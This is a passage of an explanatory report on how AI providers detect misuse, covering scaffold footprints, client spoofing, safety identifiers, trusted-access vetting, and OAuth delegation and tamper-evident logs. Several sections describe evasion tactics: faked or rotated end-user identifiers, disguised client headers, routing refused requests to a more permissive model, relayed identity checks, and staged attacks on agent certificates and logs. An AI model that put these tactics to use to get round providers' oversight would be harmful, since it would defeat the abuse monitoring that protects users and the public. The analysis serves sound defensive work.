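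Instruction files can reveal more than any other part of the footprint, because some of them state the purpose of the work. In GTG-84002, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a file used across hundreds of Claude sessions described the mission as dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood. Participants in GTG-84006, an Iranian opposition network, did not share account infrastructure, but all their workspaces contained the same playbook. Their memory files included lists of banned words and ways to avoid detection. A provider has to read the files to learn any of this, because a hash would reveal only that two accounts had loaded the same file.

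Although these traces were in the requests, Anthropic may have found the operators in other ways. It found GTG-54002 by investigating influence operations in the region, and a similar operation in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic says it has since built detections based on the behaviour of several of these groups, including GTG-54006, whose operator it expects to return with new accounts. It has not published how often those detections succeed or flag the wrong customer.

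Companies can also use footprints for purposes other than safety. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, and that it chose some of those customers by searching for strings that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. If so, a few text matches were enough to sort users by their software. Unless DeepSeek removed the strings, the forwarded requests would have looked to Anthropic like requests from an ordinary coding tool.

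### The ban on outside coding tools

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside coding tools that presented themselves as Claude Code, including the open-source coding agent OpenCode. According to VentureBeat, such tools used the login from a customer's Claude subscription and sent headers that made their requests look like Claude Code's. This could save heavy users a lot of money, because the top subscription cost a flat $200 a month, while one Hacker News user reckoned that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

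Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness." In PiunikaWeb's (2026) summary of his posts, he explained that the outside tools created unusual traffic patterns and did not send the official client's telemetry, which made it harder for Anthropic to fix bugs, manage rate limits and support users. He also acknowledged that the company's abuse filters had automatically banned some users by mistake. By 10 January he said that Anthropic had lifted all such bans it knew of.

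Many users objected, and some cancelled their subscriptions. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile" and later accused Anthropic of trying to force developers to use Claude Code. Another developer defended the company, pointing out that it had shown most people a polite error message when it could have closed their accounts or billed them at API prices. OpenCode quickly added support for ChatGPT subscriptions and launched its own $200 plan, which reportedly reached Claude through a business API connection.

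Anthropic then wrote the restriction into its consumer terms. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal blog, dates this to February, a few days after Google blocked some of its own subscribers for using its Gemini models through OpenClaw, another outside agent. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic announced it would support outside tools on paid plans again, with a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor, said the credit would be $20 to $200 depending on the subscription, and that customers who used it up could continue at standard API prices.

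The May decision suggests that cost was a large part of the dispute. Neither of Shihipar's technical complaints was about what users were doing with the tools, and Anthropic was willing to accept the same kind of software once it could charge for it separately. The ban enforced commercial terms, so it is weak evidence about detecting harm, but it does show that Anthropic could recognise at least some outside clients whose headers identified them as Claude Code. Anthropic didn't publish how many it recognised or how many mistaken bans it made, and anyone whose disguise still worked had good reason not to report it.

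Missing telemetry is a useful signal only when the provider expects one particular client, as Anthropic did with subscription logins. Customers who pay through the API may use any software, so the absence of Claude Code's telemetry there is not a sign of misuse, and someone with a stolen API key would be using the API too. Even on a subscription, a company firewall that blocks usage reports could make the official client look like an imitation.

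Anthropic has also put marks in its client that are harder to copy than a header. Source code that leaked in March 2026 shows that the client writes a computed value into each request just before sending it, apparently so that the server can recognise the real Claude Code. An attacker who studies the program closely enough could learn to compute the value himself. The value also does not stop an attacker who uses the real client, as GTG-1002 did.

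A developer known as Thereallo found a less visible mark. Malwarebytes reports that Claude Code made small changes to the line giving the date, depending on the user's time zone and the address it sent requests to. An unusual address might reveal a proxy reseller. But users had no obvious way to know that the line carried this information, and after Thereallo published the mark, resellers could look for it and remove it.

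Text matching can also misidentify the official client. pickles.news' *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* describes a test in which someone created a new project, recorded a change with the note "add HERMES.md" and asked Claude Code to say hello. The request failed with a message that the user had run out of "extra usage", which Anthropic bills separately. The error did not occur when the file name was in lower case. Anthropic's system had apparently treated the upper-case file name in the project's history as a sign of outside software.

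### Experiments on telling agents apart

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how well outsiders can recognise agents without seeing their instructions. They built a seven-page website and sent six web agents through it 30 times each. Three were the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and the others were agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For comparison, 30 people visited the same pages, and three conventional web crawlers made 30 visits each.

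The site recorded the timing of requests, the settings each visitor used to open an encrypted connection, the headers, and behaviour on the page such as mouse movements and keystrokes. A classifier was right 85.7% of the time using only timing, 82% using only headers, and 76.7% using only connection settings. With behaviour on the page, it identified every agent and every person correctly. That last test excluded the crawlers, because they do not run the script that records behaviour.

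Some differences were easy to see. Skyvern filled in forms without pressing any keys. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that a normal browser would not produce, and in 93% of AutoGen's requests, two headers indicated different browsers. All three frameworks ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the model can't explain these differences. The three companies' agents looked almost identical in their headers and connection settings but moved the mouse and typed differently. Each used its own company's model, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

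The perfect score is limited evidence of the classifier's accuracy. It mistook none of the 30 people for agents, but a classifier that misjudged almost 10% of people would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. All the visitors followed similar instructions on one website, with pages that the researchers had designed to bring out differences. Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on agents that imitate people, or on newer versions of an agent that had been left out of its training. After three requests, the combined score was only a little above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a website that wanted to block agents immediately would make many mistakes.

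An eavesdropper can recognise agents even when their traffic is encrypted. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded only the number and size of data packets travelling between users and 50 agents. Their classifier identified the right agent 86.7% of the time when its training data covered all the agents, and it still did fairly well when the traffic included unfamiliar ones. The researchers wrote prompts to bring out each agent's main functions, so agents in casual use would probably be harder to recognise.

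Zhang and colleagues also used the same patterns to guess which of 12 groups of occupations a person belonged to, based on the mix of agents the person used. The right group was among their top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. Picking three groups at random would succeed 25% of the time. Records of which software someone uses can therefore be sensitive even if they contain none of the person's words.

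Being recognisable can also put an agent's user at risk. *A Whole New World* (2025) warns that agents have more uniform fingerprints than people do, and that a malicious website could use these fingerprints to show agents a harmful page that human visitors never see.

Neither experiment tested what a model provider could do. A provider can read the instructions and tool definitions, at least while it processes a request, so it should be able to identify the scaffold more easily. The results are more relevant to the owner of a server that an agent is scanning, like the retail chain in the opening example. The chain might be able to tell that the visitor is an agent, and perhaps which one, but not who sent it.

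### The same software in different hands

A provider can identify a scaffold perfectly and still not know what its user wants. The operator in Kenya, GTG-54004, had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts, in the voice of ordinary citizens, that praised a government minister or attacked the opposition. Anthropic found that the same person used the identical template to promote retail brands. Matching the template would link all of this work, but a provider would have to read the posts to tell the political campaign from the advertising.

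GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio, used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its fixed instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. The apps presented these characters to customers as real people, but Anthropic says this deception was not visible in any single exchange. A legitimate companion app could have produced very similar usage records.

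PentAGI raises the same problem for hacking. Suppose that 30% of attackers and 0.1% of legitimate customers run a public attack framework. An attacker is then 300 times as likely as a legitimate customer to produce a match, so a match raises the odds of misuse from the 1 to 100,000 assumed earlier to about 1 to 333. A provider that banned every match would still ban hundreds of legitimate customers for each attacker. If the provider had already verified 90% of the framework's legitimate users as security testers, and none of the attackers, a match on an unverified account would have odds of about 1 to 33, which would justify a closer look but not a ban.

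Attackers can also change their software once they learn what a provider looks for. Some already do this to evade other kinds of detection. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. The dating-app studio gave parts of its code different names in more than 20 apps to defeat the app stores' similarity checks. A model could reword a scaffold's instructions and rename its tools in a few minutes.

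The work itself is harder to change. GTG-10007 could have renamed its decompiler, but it still had to decompile the products it wanted to attack, piece by piece. However, this work is also what an attacker's usage records are most likely to have in common with those of legitimate researchers. The details that would distinguish an attacker's copy of a tool from a tester's, such as a peculiar phrase in the instructions, are usually the easiest to remove.

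A footprint is even less useful when many people rent the same application. If an intruder rented the IT-support software in the opening example, his requests would have the same footprint and API key as the administrator's. The provider would need end-user identifiers from the software firm to tell the two apart.

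## OpenAI's identifiers for end users

OpenAI calls its end-user identifier a safety identifier. It is a code that an application's developer attaches to each request so that OpenAI can tell apart users who share the developer's API key.

### A code in place of a name

The developer puts the code in a field called `safety_identifier`. For the Realtime API, which handles live conversations, it goes in a header called `OpenAI-Safety-Identifier`. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says that the code should be a string unique to each user, and that developers should hash the username or email address so that OpenAI doesn't receive it. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them.

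Suppose the firm behind the IT-support application hashes the administrator's email address. OpenAI then receives the same code when she scans the web server on Monday and when she tests a password on Thursday. It can tell that one person did both, but the code doesn't contain her name.

Anyone with a list of email addresses can identify the person behind a plain hash by hashing each address and looking for a match. Two applications that hash the same address in the same way will produce the same code, so OpenAI could follow the administrator from one product to the other. A developer can prevent both the matching and the tracking by adding a secret key to the calculation, but OpenAI then loses a way to follow an attacker between products. If the administrator ever types her name into a prompt, everything under her code can be traced to her. Partly for such reasons, European law may treat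 pseudonymous codes as personal data.

### Delays, errors and blocks

OpenAI added checks for dangerous requests when it released GPT-5, and it currently restricts individual users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out separate rules for models that the company rates "High" or "Critical" for hacking ability.

| Measure | Effect | Who is affected |
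|---|---|---|
| Delayed streaming | OpenAI holds back the reply while it runs more checks, then releases it or stops the request | One user |
| `identifier blocked` error | GPT-5 rejects every later request with that identifier | One user |
| `cyber_policy` error | Access to the model stops temporarily | One user, or the whole organisation if it sends no identifiers |
| Loss of GPT-5 access | OpenAI cuts off the customer if high-risk requests continue after a warning, usually for more than seven days | The whole organisation |

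A user blocked by mistake can regain access more easily under the hacking rules than under the biology rules. OpenAI blocks an identifier for biology or chemistry only when it is highly confident of a violation, but it says it currently cannot unblock one. For hacking, it promises human review and warnings before it suspends a single user, and a customer can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. A customer that sends no identifiers has no such assurance for its users, because OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.

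OpenAI also checks each request from ZDR customers individually, and if a classifier flags a request as suspicious, OpenAI can return the `cyber_policy` error immediately, even in the middle of a reply. It still applies its thresholds for repeated suspicious activity to these customers' identifiers and organisations. OpenAI can count flags without keeping the prompts, but an investigator would have much less to review if someone disputed the count.

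Developers can retrieve a record of each enforcement case. The record contains an identifier, a warning or deactivation notice, and sometimes a reason, according to OpenAI's *Safety* reference. OpenAI also issues alerts when a request may have caused an unintended transfer or destruction of data. Alerts for ZDR requests omit the usual reason, but in eligible cases OpenAI provides a generated explanation for a limited time.

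### One attacker among 10,000 users

Suppose an application has 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, and one of them is an attacker. A classifier flags 90% of the attacker's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. On an average day, it produces 18 correct flags and about 200 false ones.

Without identifiers, the provider sees about 218 flags on one account instead of the expected 200. Chance moves the daily total by about 14 (the square root of 200), so the attacker hardly stands out. With identifiers, the provider sees 18 flags on one user and none on about 98% of the others. It could investigate everyone with at least three flags in a day. That rule would pick out an innocent user only about once every three months if the classifier's errors were independent, but they wouldn't be if the users included a security tester.

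| | No identifiers | One identifier per user |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the provider can examine | About 218 on one account | 18 on the attacker |
| Innocent users a suspension cuts off | 9,999 | 0 |
| What the attacker needs to return | Access through another application | Another login to the same application |

Identifiers also let a provider act sooner and on weaker evidence, because wrongly blocking one user does far less damage than wrongly suspending 10,000.

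But the attacker could open ten free accounts and send two requests a day from each, so that no account could reach three flags. The application's sign-up process limits how reliable the identifier can be, so OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It also advises them to make users register and log in, and says requiring a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further.

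### Similar fields at other companies

Anthropic's equivalent field is `metadata.user_id`. Anthropic asks for a random or hashed code, tells developers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers, and says it may use the code to help detect abuse. Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's documentation describes what happens to a flagged user.

Amazon Bedrock lets customers attach their own tags to a request, such as the name of a team. A customer could use a tag to record a code for an end user, but AWS stores the tags only in the customer's optional log, which AWS says it cannot read. The tags can therefore help a customer trace one of its users, but they don't give AWS another way to detect abuse.

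Vercel runs a gateway that forwards developers' requests to different models. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a single field for an end user's code that works across several providers. The gateway converts the field to OpenAI's or Anthropic's format, including for models on Bedrock, and keeps the code itself the same if a request moves to another provider. Two providers could therefore recognise the same user if they compared records. On Bedrock, the code may be of little use to the model's developer, because AWS says the developer cannot see the traffic.

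### When the identifier is false

A provider has to trust the developer about who is behind an identifier. A careless developer might send the same value for everyone, so blocking one attacker would block all of that developer's users. Another might create a new value for every session, which would stop the provider from linking a user's requests over time.

Someone with a stolen API key can also send any value or leave the field empty. A missing or differently formatted identifier could reveal the theft if the key's owner always sends identifiers in a particular format. But a thief who has seen the application's code or a few of its logs could copy the format.

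Resellers have a reason to send false identifiers, because accurate ones would expose their customers. Anthropic's September report describes an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen customers, one of whom wrote the poxvirus grant application. Anthropic's classifiers did not block that work, partly because the application focused on weakening the virus. With accurate identifiers, Anthropic could have examined the work separately from the other customers' messages.

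The reseller could defeat this in several ways. It could use one identifier for all its customers, who would then look like a single, very busy person with many interests. It could use a new identifier for every request, which would prevent Anthropic from accumulating evidence about any customer, although thousands of users who each appear once would look odd. A reseller that invented twelve users and randomly assigned each real request to one of them would be harder to detect. Each invented user would then appear to send about a twelfth of the poxvirus requests, mixed with other people's work.

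The reseller's account shared proxies with banned accounts and had a randomly generated email address. A reseller can change both, but that takes more effort than typing a different code into a field.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a platform served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its developer built a system that sent a more permissive model the biology requests that Claude was likely to refuse. A test of the software would fail if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. Any identifier this developer supplied would be of little use, because the developer was working to keep its users away from Anthropic's safeguards.

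### Verified users and trusted access

Providers can ask users for proof of identity instead of relying on an identifier from the developer. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail.

Criminals already have ways around such checks. GTG-50020, the group that stole keys from an AI vendor, used automation to pass identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later. It also sent victims to a fake verification page that relayed everything to the real one, and captured their documents and verified sessions as they completed the genuine check. Anthropic does not say that the group opened Claude accounts this way, but these methods would work against any company that relies on a similar online check.

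Trusted-access programmes place fewer restrictions on people they have vetted. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that restrictions had hindered legitimate work because it is often unclear whether a security request is defensive. In the programme's early months, OpenAI's systems rerouted some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* told affected users they could regain access by joining the programme.

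The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue is mainly for defensive work, while Red covers authorised attacks and exploit development. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity, have an eligible paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the account requirements. Organisations go through a separate process, and approval for Blue does not include Red.

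The physical key makes a verified account harder to steal, because the secret inside it cannot be copied to another device. It offers less protection to organisations that use the API, because their access depends on an approved project's API key. Anyone who stole that API key could presumably get the project's reduced restrictions. OpenAI guards against this for GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable hacking model, by accepting API requests only from approved network addresses by default. It also requires ZDR customers to set up Private Safety Processing.

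Daybreak approval lets a customer use a model but does not define which computers the customer may test, so a verified tester could still attack the wrong company, by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI therefore tells developers of security agents to compare each sensitive tool call with the approved scope of the job, and to stop if no review is possible. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI also checks whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. Cryptographic proof of delegation might provide the trustworthy record of authorisation that such a check needs.

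Some evidence suggests that trusted access helps defenders. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review of 27 software projects by two European Union security bodies. The software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. However, the review also used other companies' models, and its results don't show whether vetting kept out attackers. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many approved users it later caught misusing their access, and even that count would leave out those it didn't catch.

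Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can avoid vetting by using freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. This is a serious drawback of any vetting system.

Anthropic argues that frontier biology capabilities also need trusted-access programmes, since a classifier cannot reliably detect a researcher's intent. Its own cases show that checking identities would not be enough, because the people involved were working scientists and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. One application for research on the chikungunya virus worried Anthropic partly because the work would take place at a military institute. A programme would have to judge institutions and projects as well as individuals, and people would disagree about which to trust.

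### Wrongful blocks and lost anonymity

OpenAI has admitted that a technical error in its verification process removed Daybreak access from some Blue users. It told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum user describes losing more than a month of approved access this way and then failing the new check. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. According to OpenAI's help pages, support can neither override a verification decision nor explain the checks behind it.

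In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another user, a security researcher, reported passing the identity check run by Persona, an outside company, but still being refused. They said Anthropic's comparable programme had accepted them immediately. Nobody has independently checked these complaints, and people whose verification worked have little reason to post, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. But if many legitimate testers fail verification, being unverified is weaker evidence of misuse.

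OpenAI says an automated safety notice does not by itself mean that a user broke the rules. Users can appeal, but the reply may not help them avoid another warning. The developer who posted *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* explained an entire software project in an appeal. The reply did not identify the prompt that caused the warning or the policy OpenAI thought it had violated. A more detailed reply would help honest developers, but it would also help attackers learn what to change.

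A person who uses OpenAI's models through someone else's application may have no OpenAI account from which to appeal a block, so they depend on the application's developer to pass on the notice and argue for them. If the developer thinks a permanent block is wrong, it could give the user a new identifier. But a dishonest developer could do the same for an attacker, and OpenAI could not tell from the new identifier which had happened.

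Verification also removes the anonymity that a hashed identifier partly protects. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complained in August 2025 that OpenAI refused them access even after they gave personal documents to Persona, its verifier. Someone who publishes security research under a pseudonym must now either reveal their identity to OpenAI and Persona or use a more restricted model.

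## Recording who authorised an agent's action

A provider can use an end-user identifier to see which user sent a request, but not what that user allowed an agent to do. A company that runs agents needs a record of that permission, because an agent often acts several steps after a person last approved anything. By then, one agent may have handed part of the job to another, and the final request to a database may include only the last agent's name.

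### One payment report in three records

Suppose an employee in an accounts department asks a reporting agent for a report on October's supplier payments. The reporting agent hands the data collection to a query agent, which reads the payments database. A log of the authority chain could contain these records, all from the same morning.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Employee | Employee | Employee |
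| Agent | Reporting agent | Query agent | Query agent |
| Parent record | None | Record 1 | Record 2 |
| Permitted scope | Read all payments, write reports | Read October payments | Read October payments |
| Expiry | 12:00 | 9:30 | 9:30 |
| Approval | Employee, 9:00 | Automatic, under record 1 | Automatic, under record 2 |
| Action | Start the report | Take over the data collection | Read 1,240 payments |

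The parent field links these entries into a chain, so an investigator can trace the database read back to the employee's approval at 9:00. Without that field, she would have only three entries with similar times. On a busy morning the reporting agent might be working for a dozen employees at once, and the times alone might not show whose approval led to the read.

The database's own log covers only the last step. If the query agent logs in with the employee's password, that log won't show that an agent was involved. In an August 2026 blog post, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that shared credentials like these make it hard to establish who carried out an action, which matters especially for financial transactions and medical records, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese trade article about the post.

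The approval field can also be misleading. The employee approved one step herself, and software approved the other two because they fell within limits she had already accepted. The company could ask her to confirm every step, but NIST warned that people who see constant approval requests start to accept them without reading, so the log would contain many approvals that show only that someone clicked. NIST pointed to work on approving in advance a "flight plan" that limits what an agent may do.

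### Permissions that only shrink

A delegate should never receive more permission than its delegator holds. For the records above, the rule is

scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent) and expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent),

where ⊆ means that the parent's scope contains everything in the child's. Now suppose that the third record looked like this:

| Field | Record 3, altered |
|---|---|
| Parent record | Record 2 |
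| Permitted scope | Read October payments, change bank details |
| Expiry | 9:30 |
| Action | Change the bank account of one supplier |

This record breaks the rule because record 2 gives no permission to change anything. Even if the employee's job allows her to change bank details, she did not pass that permission on. The database's log would be much less help, because it might show only a known employee doing something she is entitled to do.

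If the chain is complete, a checker only needs to compare each record with its parent. If record 3 fits within record 2, and record 2 fits within record 1, then record 3 also fits within record 1. But if record 2 is missing, the checker can compare record 3 only with record 1, and would accept a read of September's payments even though record 2 had limited the query agent to October.

### How OAuth tokens name the people and agents involved

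OAuth is a widely used way to give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorisation server issues a token, which the software presents to the service it needs to access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. It is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

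In the example, the reporting agent calls the query agent with a token issued for the employee. The query agent then sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the employee it is acting for, and an actor token, which represents the query agent itself. If the server grants the request, it issues a new token for the database that names the employee in a field called `sub` and the query agent in a field called `act`. The reporting agent can be nested inside the `act` field as an earlier actor, and each further agent in the chain adds another level of nesting.

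The actor token is optional. Without it, the new token names only the employee, and the database cannot distinguish the agent from her. Jones and colleagues call this "impersonation" and reserve "delegation" for tokens that identify both the employee and the agent. They leave the choice to each company's policy. Delegation is better for detecting misuse because it keeps the agent's name in the database's log.

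When the database decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". A database that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that the reporting agent appears in the history, even if the company has just discovered that someone tampered with that agent. The security team can still search the logs for the agent's name and investigate what it passed on.

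The standard also leaves several decisions to whoever runs the authorisation server. It does not require the new token to have a narrower scope than the old one. Scope names mean different things on different services, so software can't tell whether "reports.full" on one system is wider than "payments.read" on another unless someone has mapped one system's scopes to the other's. The server can check the `may_act` field, which lists who may act for the employee. If the server doesn't check who is requesting the exchange, a thief could trade one stolen token for others.

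An exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the company cancels the employee's token at 9:10, the query agent's token may keep working until 9:30 unless the company has built its own system for passing on cancellations. Short token lifetimes reduce this problem, and one token in the standard's examples lasts a minute.

### Proposals for identifying agents

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues (2024), proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information that others can look up before dealing with the instance. If an agent were scanning a server, the server's owner could use the identifier to find out whom to contact. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues (2025), proposes extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with credentials that tie an agent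 to the person it acts for and to the limits that person set on what the agent may do.

An attacker who runs his own scaffold can leave out an identifier, so either proposal would mainly help services that refuse agents without one. Until most agents carry credentials, such a service would also turn away many harmless agents whose developers haven't adopted the scheme.

Several people at the IETF have proposed ways to fill the gaps in token exchange. In the first version of *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, dated 1 May, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) explained that token exchange does not define how to preserve and validate the path of delegation. Their proposal defines six ways to carry a chain from one exchange to the next, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see. For example, a service may see all of it, a selected part or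 only the current actor. Showing only part of a chain keeps a company's internal arrangements private but gives an outside service less to check.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to describe delegation across the several kinds of token that companies use. A March 2026 version defines a common structure for the `act` field and a way to classify actors by type. It also covers how to tie tokens to cryptographic keys, for both the current actor and earlier ones, which would make it harder to fabricate a delegation history.

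Both documents are Internet-Drafts, not IETF standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after about six months unless someone renews it. The June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December 2026, and McGuinness's April version was due to expire on 1 November.

NIST is also at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

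On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a blog post by Booth and three colleagues. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also call for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

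NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, will eventually publish a practice guide with example systems, but it may not appear for some time. In mid-November, the centre was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which listed a draft project description as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September executive order made the federal agencies' term for AI.) In the meantime, companies have to choose their own formats for authority records, which will make it harder to follow a chain of authority from one company's agent to another's.

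### Hash chains and signatures

A log of permissions is useful only if an attacker can't quietly rewrite it. As Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, anyone with access to the storage behind ordinary OpenTelemetry traces can change, delete or reorder entries without detection. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

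h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here record(i) is the *i*th entry, h(i) is the hash stored with it, and H is a hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same output.

Suppose an attacker changes the scope in record 2 from "Read October payments" to "Read all payments". An auditor who recalculates h(2) will get a different value from the one in the log. If the attacker also replaces h(2), h(3) will no longer match, because it was calculated from the original h(2). To hide the change, the attacker must therefore recalculate every hash from record 2 to the end of the log.

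A hash chain alone gives little protection against an attacker who can rewrite the whole log, because recomputing the hashes takes very little time on a modern computer. Zhou's prototype could check a log of 100,000 records, including the signatures, in about 3.5 seconds. To make such rewriting detectable, the company can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control. If an attacker then rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match the outside copy.

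Digital signatures offer another defence. An agent signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. In Zhou's design, both the sender and the receiver sign each record. The query agent would therefore need the reporting agent's private key to forge a record showing that the reporting agent had requested all payments.

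These methods protect the records a system has written, but they don't make those records true or complete.

| Problem | Why the log still passes the check | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The first entry is false | The hash protects the text whether or not it is true | The employee's own account, or the login system's records |
| Someone uses stolen credentials | The thief can make valid signatures | A change from the owner's normal behaviour |
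| The software never logs an action | There is no record to hash or sign | The database's own log |
| Someone cuts off the end | Records 1 and 2 form a valid chain without record 3 | An outside copy of h(3) |

An outside copy can reveal tampering only with records that existed when the company sent it. If the company sends the latest hash once an hour, an attacker can delete up to an hour of new records without creating a mismatch. Zhou's design has one organisation keep the whole log, and he assumes it does not leave out or reorder records. A company that suspects its own staff cannot safely assume this.

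The log can store hashes of prompts and outputs instead of the text, which limits how much private information it exposes. During an investigation, the parties produce the original text and the investigator checks it against the hashes. But a hash cannot restore deleted text, so the investigator may be able to prove that an exchange took place without knowing what was in it.

### An experiment on binding an agent to its tools

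Zhou's paper, published in March 2026, deals mainly with changes in an agent's capabilities that ordinary credentials don't reflect. For example, a company may approve an agent with two harmless tools and issue it a certificate. If the agent later gains a web browser, the certificate remains valid, although the agent can now do much more than the company approved.

In Zhou's system, the certificate contains the name of the agent's model and a hash of its complete tool list. The system recalculates the hash whenever the agent requests access, and refuses if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. For open-source tools the hash covers the source code, so it changes if someone replaces the code but keeps the tool's name. For closed tools it covers only the public description, so it doesn't change if someone alters the code but leaves the description the same.

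The certificates also follow the rule that delegation can't expand permissions. A delegate's certificate can't allow more models, more frequent requests or more sensitive access than its parent's. It must also allow fewer further delegations than its parent's, so every chain eventually ends.

Zhou tested the system on a group of five agents that used Claude models. A coordinator directed four others that did research, analysis, writing and review. He then staged seven attacks:

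| Attack | How the system detected it |
|---|---|
| The research agent gained an unapproved tool | The tool was missing from its certificate |
| The analysis agent ran on a different Claude model | The model did not match its certificate |
| The writing agent received work through a false delegation | It had no valid chain of certificates |
| Someone altered the log | The hash chain broke |
| Someone replaced the code of a research tool | The hash of the tool list changed |
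| The review agent exceeded the limit on delegation | Its depth allowance did not permit it |
| The analysis agent returned an attacker's text as its model's answer | Running the model again gave a different answer |

The system detected all seven. OAuth alone, OpenTelemetry alone and a setup with no protection detected none of them. The system raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, which included 630 tool calls. The checks and logging added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds.

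The perfect score shows that the checks work as designed, but it is weak evidence of how they would fare against an attacker who studies them. Zhou built the system and staged the attacks, most of which break exactly the rules it enforces. OAuth's score of zero is unsurprising, because OAuth was never meant to check an agent's tool list. Zero false alarms in 90 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.3%, which would be far too high for a busy service.

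In the last attack, the agent's certificate, tools and listed model were all correct. But the check that caught it may wrongly flag honest agents, because it requires the new answer to match the original in at least 85% of characters. When Zhou ran the same prompts repeatedly, the answers matched by an average of only 82.3% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.9% on Kimi K2.5. Claude Sonnet 4 is the model named on the analysis agent's certificate in another of the attacks. Ten milliseconds is far too short to run a model again, so the clean runs, which raised no false alarms, probably didn't include this check and can't be used to judge it.

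Storage should not be a serious obstacle. Zhou's records took about 250 bytes each. A service with 10 million sessions a day and 40 tool calls per session would add about 100 gigabytes of records a day, which is modest for a service of that size.

### Holding one agent responsible for another

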